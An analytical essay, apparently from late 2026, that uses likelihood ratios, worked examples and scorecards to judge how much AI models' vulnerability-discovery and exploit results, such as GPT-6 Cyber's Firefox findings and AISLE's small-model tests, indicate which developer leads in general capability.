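One objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing which code to show the models. A program such as the FreeBSD kernel has a huge number of functions, and a model searching on its own doesn't know which of them to look at. Fort acknowledges this. He also gave the models hints in some cases, and describes their results as an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

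Chase Brower raised another objection after giving one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the same test on more models, most of them three times, and published the results. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the corrected code, and only one model was right every time. Finding the flaw in the original code is much weaker evidence of skill if the model would have reported one anyway.

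False positives matter even more in a search of a whole program, because almost all of the code is safe. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions have a flaw. A model that flags all ten, but also flags 5% of the safe functions, will produce about 500 false alarms, so only about one report in 51 will be real. The models in Fort's test had false alarm rates far above 5%, although they were judging code that had just been corrected, which is probably harder to judge than ordinary code.

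Fort replies that a good harness can make up for both weaknesses. It can divide a program into small pieces, point the model at the most promising ones and test each suspected flaw before a person sees it. Anthropic's harness similarly ranked files and checked findings. Cheap models could also search everything, whereas a company with an expensive model might have to choose where to look.

AISLE's own discoveries give this reply some support. The company has searched real software since mid-2025, and Fort reports more than 180 confirmed CVEs in over 30 projects, including five in curl and 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE found all 12 of the vulnerabilities fixed in one OpenSSL release. Since the company started well before April 2026, its record shows that a good system could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview.

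The record doesn't show that the eight small models could have done the same. Fort says that AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and that its best results came from other developers' models, but he doesn't say how many discoveries came from small ones. He also doesn't give the cost of the searches or the number of false alarms that AISLE's staff had to reject. AISLE could test whether small models are enough with a fairly simple experiment, in which a small model and a frontier model each search the same program from the start, within AISLE's own system and on the same budget.

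AISLE has a commercial reason to prefer Fort's conclusion because it sells a system that works with any developer's models. That system would appeal much less to customers who believed they needed Mythos Preview. The tests are still worth considering because Fort published the full transcripts and added the unfavorable results after Brower's criticism. Anthropic has the opposite interest, and it withheld the details of most of its findings while maintainers worked on fixes.

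The tests support the narrow conclusion that recognizing some serious flaws in a short piece of code no longer requires a frontier model. Publishing one striking flaw is therefore little evidence that a developer leads in discovery, unless its model also had to find the right place to look.

### Budgets, attempts and failures

A count of discoveries is hard to interpret without knowing how much searching it took. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, an average of a few hundred dollars each. A comparison with another model would need the cost of the whole search, not just the run that found the flaw.

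Developers publish this information unevenly. OpenAI gave the budget for its Linux search and the number of candidates at each stage, but the reports on its Firefox search give only the 81 successes. Anthropic said how many Firefox files Opus 4.6 had searched but not what the search cost, though it did report spending about $4,000 on trying to exploit the flaws afterwards. LWN, a Linux news site, quotes a passage in which Anthropic mentioned several thousand scans of the Linux kernel with Mythos Preview.

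The number of attempts matters because a model doesn't find the same flaws every time. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each run of a model has a 2% chance of finding each one. After 50 runs, the model will have found about 64. If a second developer then runs an equally good model 50 times on the remaining 36, it will find about 23 more. The second developer could truthfully announce 23 flaws that earlier AI searches had missed, even though its model is no better. Some of the 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found may be of this kind, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many without knowing the number of runs in each search.

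Failures can also be informative. When Mozilla's engineers read the records of their searches, they saw many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close that route. A count of discoveries leaves out these attempts, so it would make a model look weaker on well-designed software even if the model had searched just as skillfully.

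Whole searches can fail too, and a developer has little reason to announce that its model found nothing in a program. Suppose two equally good models each find 100 flaws across ten programs. The first developer publishes all ten results, an average of ten flaws per program. The second publishes only its best result, 40 flaws in one program. The second model looks four times as good because its developer left out the other nine searches.

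A test that starts with a list of known flaws avoids several of these problems. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in OpenAI's test on web applications. Finding 81 unknown flaws in Firefox is a greater achievement, but the percentage is easier to interpret because it also shows how many flaws the model missed, about six in ten. If Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on the same applications with the same budget, readers could compare the two percentages directly.

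## How much a vulnerability result should change the judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a test in which both companies' best models search the same code on the same budget. A reader who learns that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox therefore has to decide how far to trust imperfect evidence. A likelihood ratio helps with this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio updates them:

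$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{1-P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{1-P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

- $H$ is the claim, for example that OpenAI has the best general model.
- $E$ is the evidence, for example a record number of discovered flaws.
- $P(H)$ is the probability of the claim before the evidence arrives, and $P(H\mid E)$ is the probability afterwards.
- The last fraction is the likelihood ratio.

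Suppose a reader gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each a one in three chance of having the best general model, or odds of 1 to 2. One of them then announces a record count from a search that nobody else controlled. If the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 0.75 to 1 and the probability rises to 43%. If the evidence is instead a controlled comparison with a ratio of 4, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 67%. These ratios, and the probabilities here and in the examples below, are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

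The starting point matters as much as the ratio. A developer that began at 5% would reach only 17% after the controlled comparison.

An impressive result can also have a ratio close to 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that had not yet reached users, so it did not have to find the flaws unaided. This would have been astonishing a few years ago, but Z.ai is months behind the leading developers, so a result like this is little evidence that a developer leads.

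### Ten searches and one announcement

A developer chooses which searches to publicize. Suppose each search by a developer without a real lead has a 10% chance of looking like a record, perhaps because the developer picked a program nobody had examined closely. If it runs ten independent searches, the chance that at least one looks like a record is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

A developer with a real lead also benefits from extra tries. If its chance per search is 40%, the likelihood ratio depends on the number of searches as follows:

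| Searches before the announcement | Chance of a record without a lead | Chance of a record with a lead | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lead, starting from 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 67% |
| 3 | 27% | 78% | 2.9 | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% | 1.5 | 43% |
| 30 | 96% | nearly 100% | 1.04 | 34% |

The same search can therefore have a ratio of 4 if the developer committed in advance to publishing it, or 1.5 if the developer picked it from ten. After 30 private searches, a record is almost no evidence of who leads.

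Outsiders rarely know how many searches a developer made. The cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic published in April don't show how many searches failed. Cost probably hasn't limited the number of searches much, since every leading developer could afford several on the scale of OpenAI's Linux search, which cost about $1.2 million at customer prices. OpenAI expected to spend roughly that much on compute every 13 minutes in 2026.

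For the same reason, a rival's silence is weak evidence that its model would have done worse. The rival may have found just as many flaws and be waiting for maintainers to fix them, or its researchers may have worked on something else.

### Four reports of one campaign

News coverage can make a single result look like several. Within a few days of GPT-6 Cyber's release, four outlets reported the 81 Firefox flaws and 948 Linux exploits: Help Net Security, Channel NewsAsia in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026), ETV Bharat in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) and The Vanguard USA in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). All four got these figures from OpenAI, directly or through other outlets. The Vanguard USA relayed reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

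Giving each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would multiply the odds by about 5 and raise a one-in-three probability to 72%. The probability should still be 43%, because once OpenAI had announced the figures, the other reports were about equally likely whether or not it led.

Extra coverage can even introduce errors. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had patched all the vulnerabilities. But Channel NewsAsia reported that Mozilla had only begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical Linux findings to maintainers. ETV Bharat reported that other fixes were still in progress. To learn how much has been confirmed, readers have to check with Mozilla and the Linux maintainers.

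Mozilla's severity ratings make it much less likely that OpenAI exaggerated the Firefox result. They are part of the reason to give the count a ratio of 1.5 instead of something closer to 1, so they should not raise it again.

The Firefox result adds little to the Linux result, because both searches used the same model and OpenAI chose to publish both. A developer whose model built 948 Linux exploits will probably do well on a browser too, whether or not a rival's model is better. Suppose that, given the Linux result, the chance of such a Firefox result is 80% for a leader and 70% for another strong developer. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, which raises the probability that OpenAI leads from 43% to 46%.

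### Best at exploits, best overall, or best next year

The same evidence can strongly support one claim about a developer and barely affect another:

| Claim about the developer | Before | After an uncontrolled record count | After a controlled exploit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the best model for building exploits | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| It has the best general model | 33% | 43% | 67% |
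| It will have the best general model in a year | 33% | 36% | 42% |

The top row uses ratios of 2 and 10 because an exploit test measures that skill directly. The bottom row assumes that today's leader has a 50% chance of leading in a year and the other two have a 25% chance each. After the controlled comparison, the developer's chance of leading next year is 0.67 × 50% + 0.33 × 25%, or 42%. Even readers who were certain who leads today could give that developer only a 50% chance of leading next year.

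The history of these tests would make it hard to justify giving today's leader more than 50%. In April, Mythos Preview had the best exploit results. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's 32-step network attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and that AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up or only jumped once. Because two developers beat the trend within weeks of each other, the April results are better evidence that the whole field was improving quickly than that either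 developer would stay ahead.

### From security to general capability

The 67% in the middle row assumes a close connection between security skills and general capability. If an exploit comparison has a ratio of 10 for the claim about exploits, and there are three equally likely leaders, its ratio for the claim about general capability is

$$R=\frac{1+9q}{1+9(1-q)/2}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the developer with the best general model also has the best model for exploits. A ratio of 4 requires $q$ to be about 0.78. If $q$ is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the probability of a general lead rises only to 46%. If $q$ is one in three, the two kinds of lead are unrelated and the exploit result says nothing about general capability.

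The record for 2026 gives a rough idea of $q$:

| Time in 2026 | Developer with the prominent security result | General ranking at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | OpenAI led Epoch AI's index, which did not include Mythos Preview |
| Summer | OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the network attack | Anthropic led Epoch AI's index by 0.8 points |
| September | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench | OpenAI led Epoch AI's index by two points |
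| November | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Cyber | Anthropic led the Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indices |

The same developer was first in both columns only in September, but the other three cases are not clear evidence against inferring a general lead from a security result. In April the index left out the model in question, in the summer the gap was well within the margin of error, and in November OpenAI's security result came from a specialized model.

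The general rankings also differed in November. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it also ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. On Arena, Google had the top three models and Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place, according to IT之家. OpenAI was not first in any of these rankings, though it made its biggest security announcement that month.

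The month before, the leading developers had been very close in general capabilities. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch's index and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

### Was Mythos Preview ahead in general?

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. Its position on the general index is less certain because Epoch published no score for it. In May, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the general index. He used a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, who had converted scores from Anthropic's internal version of the index to Epoch's scale.

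Anthropic's own scores seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that they showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. But a commenter on the post pointed out that Naam's graph used the same scores. Todd and Naam compared those scores with other models differently, so citing both would not provide two independent measurements.

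Both readings also have weaknesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, suggests that the claim in its title would be an overstatement if Anthropic had optimized its models for its internal benchmarks. The essay also questions Naam's conversion, which he made with the help of a Claude model, because the score for the older Claude 3 Opus does not seem to match. It adds that Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than earlier Claude models, in which case the jump might not continue.

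Epoch AI's later data can be used to check this without the conversion. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview and scored 162.5. A trend line through Epoch's listed record-holders, rising 14 points a year, would have reached about 159.4 on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, it was about three points, or two to three months, ahead of that trend. If Anthropic improved the model before June, the lead would be smaller.

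So Marcus was roughly right about general capability, but this doesn't count against the much larger jump in exploit-building. His view is compatible with Fox's conclusion in *5 Takes on Mythos* that Mythos Preview's general gains were at least in line with the historical trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, scored 161.7 on the general index. Anthropic's general lead in April was therefore probably small, if it had one.

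### Why the connection is only partial

Finding and exploiting flaws requires a model to read code, plan and keep working on a long task, and these skills are useful elsewhere. Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for security and that its new security abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the security result is evidence of a better general model.

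Security and general capability also improved together in OpenAI's models. On FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Astra also scored several points higher than Sol on Epoch's general index.

Comparisons between developers are less consistent. The Decoder reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 short security tasks, but Epoch AI puts GLM-5.2 at 152.0 on the general index and Opus 4.6 at 155.0. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5, which scores 150.0 on the general index. Assuming that equal security scores mean equal general capability would overrate GLM-5.2 on the first test and slightly underrate it on the second.

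Marcus gives a reason to expect such mismatches. He thinks the techniques behind recent models work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can easily check an exploit, because the attack either takes control of the program or fails. Legal advice and business strategy can't be checked this way, so progress there may be slower.

His complaint that METR's time horizons require success only half the time also matters here, because many jobs need far greater reliability. Searching for vulnerabilities needs much less reliability, because the developer can run a model a thousand times and keep the few successes. A model can therefore have an excellent record in security and still be too unreliable for work in which each mistake has serious consequences.

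The evidence suggests a real but loose connection. A $q$ of about 0.6 seems reasonable. This gives a controlled exploit comparison a ratio of 2.3, which raises the probability of a general lead from 33% to 53%. A ratio of 4 would raise it to 67%, which is probably too high unless the test also covers a good range of other work.

### Models trained for security

The connection is weaker still when a developer has trained the model specifically for security. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol by training it to find zero-days and combine exploits, and by reducing its refusals. It built GPT-6 Cyber from Astra in the same way. These models can improve a developer's security results even if its general model has not changed.

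Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos 5.2, released four days after GPT-6 Cyber. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. A good security result from Mythos 5.2 would therefore be better evidence about Anthropic's general model than a similar result from GPT-6 Cyber would be about OpenAI's.

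Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 in an internal test of rediscovering known flaws. Fable 5.2 is seven points above Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, so a clear general improvement came with a fairly small gain in rediscovery. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both remembered some of the known flaws, the test may understate the difference in their ability to find new ones.

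Astra's security results are a better guide to OpenAI's general position than GPT-6 Cyber's. OpenAI claims, according to Help Net Security, that GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra doesn't refuse. At least some of the specialized model's advantage therefore comes from skill that Astra lacks.

### Why a company might hold a model back

Skeptics attribute striking security claims to developers' interest in seeming to be ahead. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors. It argues that the releases call for more skepticism than they usually get, not that everything in them is false.

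Fox replies that hype is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. A company that spends more than $1 billion training a model cannot earn that money back if it withholds the model. Anthropic was competing fiercely with OpenAI at the time, so withholding the model as a publicity stunt would have been expensive.

Restricting access may have cost Anthropic less revenue than it seems, because the company may not have had enough compute to serve many more customers. Second Thoughts describes Anthropic as short of compute in the spring, with frequent outages and tighter usage limits. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus 4.6, which suggests that it needed much more compute to run.

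Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, and a reputation for having the most powerful model would have helped the offering. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision in April, but it means lost sales were not the only financial consideration.

Anthropic could have limited the danger without restricting the whole model. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that it release Mythos to everyone and have it refuse security requests. Anthropic did something similar in June with Fable 5. The timing fits both the compute explanation, since Anthropic had by then agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, and the safety explanation, since its partners had had two months to fix flaws.

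Alternative explanations for the restriction lower its likelihood ratio as evidence of danger. Suppose Anthropic had a 60% chance of restricting a dangerous model and a 20% chance of restricting an ordinary one. The decision would then have a ratio of 3 in favor of danger. If the compute shortage and the coming share sale raise the chance of restricting an ordinary model to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5. The decision would still be evidence that the model was dangerous, but only about as strong as an uncontrolled vulnerability count.

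Even the stronger ratio would concern what Anthropic believed about its own model. Anthropic could have sincerely worried about Mythos Preview while OpenAI had an equally capable model that it had not yet released. The exploit benchmarks and AISI's tests were better evidence on that point. They also made Anthropic's motives less important for the claims they covered. Motives still matter for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws whose details it withheld.

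OpenAI gave up much less by restricting GPT-6 Cyber, because it kept selling Astra to everyone else and the main customers for a security model are security teams. The restriction is consistent with real concern, but OpenAI gave up too little for it to be strong evidence of that concern.

### FutureSearch's scorecard

A vulnerability result is only one signal, and people who combine several often use a scorecard. Around the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five laboratories on five criteria to forecast which would lead at the end of the year. A rank of 1 is best:

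| Laboratory | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but the author chose Anthropic because he gave more weight to talent and to automating research and development. He expected the winner to be whichever company could best use AI to speed up its own research. He did not publish numerical weights, but any weight above 1.75 on those two criteria puts Anthropic first. Doubling them, for example, gives Anthropic an average of 2.14 and Google 2.29.

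Other reasonable changes produce other winners:

| Version of the scorecard | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Talent and R&D automation doubled | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.57 |
| Talent and R&D automation combined into one criterion | 3.0 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
| Data left out | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| The three best models tied at rank 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Compute ranked by estimated use in December 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

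The talent and automation columns have identical ranks. Doubling the weight of both gives that one ordering four of the seven votes, while combining them gives it one of four and puts Google well ahead. The two criteria overlap because good researchers build good tools, which attract more researchers.

Coding ability also counts more than once. It contributes to Anthropic's first place for model quality, and Claude Code is the main reason for Anthropic's first place in R&D automation. Adding a column for vulnerability discovery after the Mythos announcement would credit Anthropic for much of the same skill a third time.

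Leaving out the data column is defensible on FutureSearch's own reasoning. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic had the best model with the least data, and concludes that data matters less than people think. Without that column, Anthropic ranks first even if talent and automation get no extra weight.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the laboratories are. The author calls the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied", but the scorecard still ranks them 1, 2 and 3. If all three get a 2, OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic under equal weights. If the weights on talent and automation are doubled instead, Anthropic and Google tie at 2.29, so Anthropic's advantage there depends on a difference in model quality that the author considers negligible.

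The compute ranks depend on what a reader wants to measure. The author put Anthropic last and xAI second, partly because of xAI's plans for its Colossus site and partly because Anthropic uses other companies' chips. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each laboratory was using in December 2025 put OpenAI first, then Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Using that order, the three leading companies have the same average.

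A better method than ranking would keep the distances between models' scores and the uncertainty in them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI changed its index to allow direct comparisons between two models. Readers can use such a comparison to estimate how likely it is that one model is ahead, which they can't get from a rank. They can then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each further signal, provided they first consider how much of that signal the index already covers.

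Suppose a reader gave OpenAI a one-in-three chance of a general lead at the start of November. GPT-6 Cyber's results might multiply the odds by 1.5, while that month's general rankings, which ranked other developers higher, might divide them by 3. The probability would then be 20%, lower than before OpenAI's security announcement. The general rankings should have the larger effect because they measure general capability more directly, though they cover only released models.

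By late November, FutureSearch's choice of Anthropic looked right on the Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indices but wrong on Arena. A correct forecast would only mildly support FutureSearch's weights. If good weights pick the winner 60% of the time and a guess among three contenders does so 33%, one correct pick has a likelihood ratio of 1.8.
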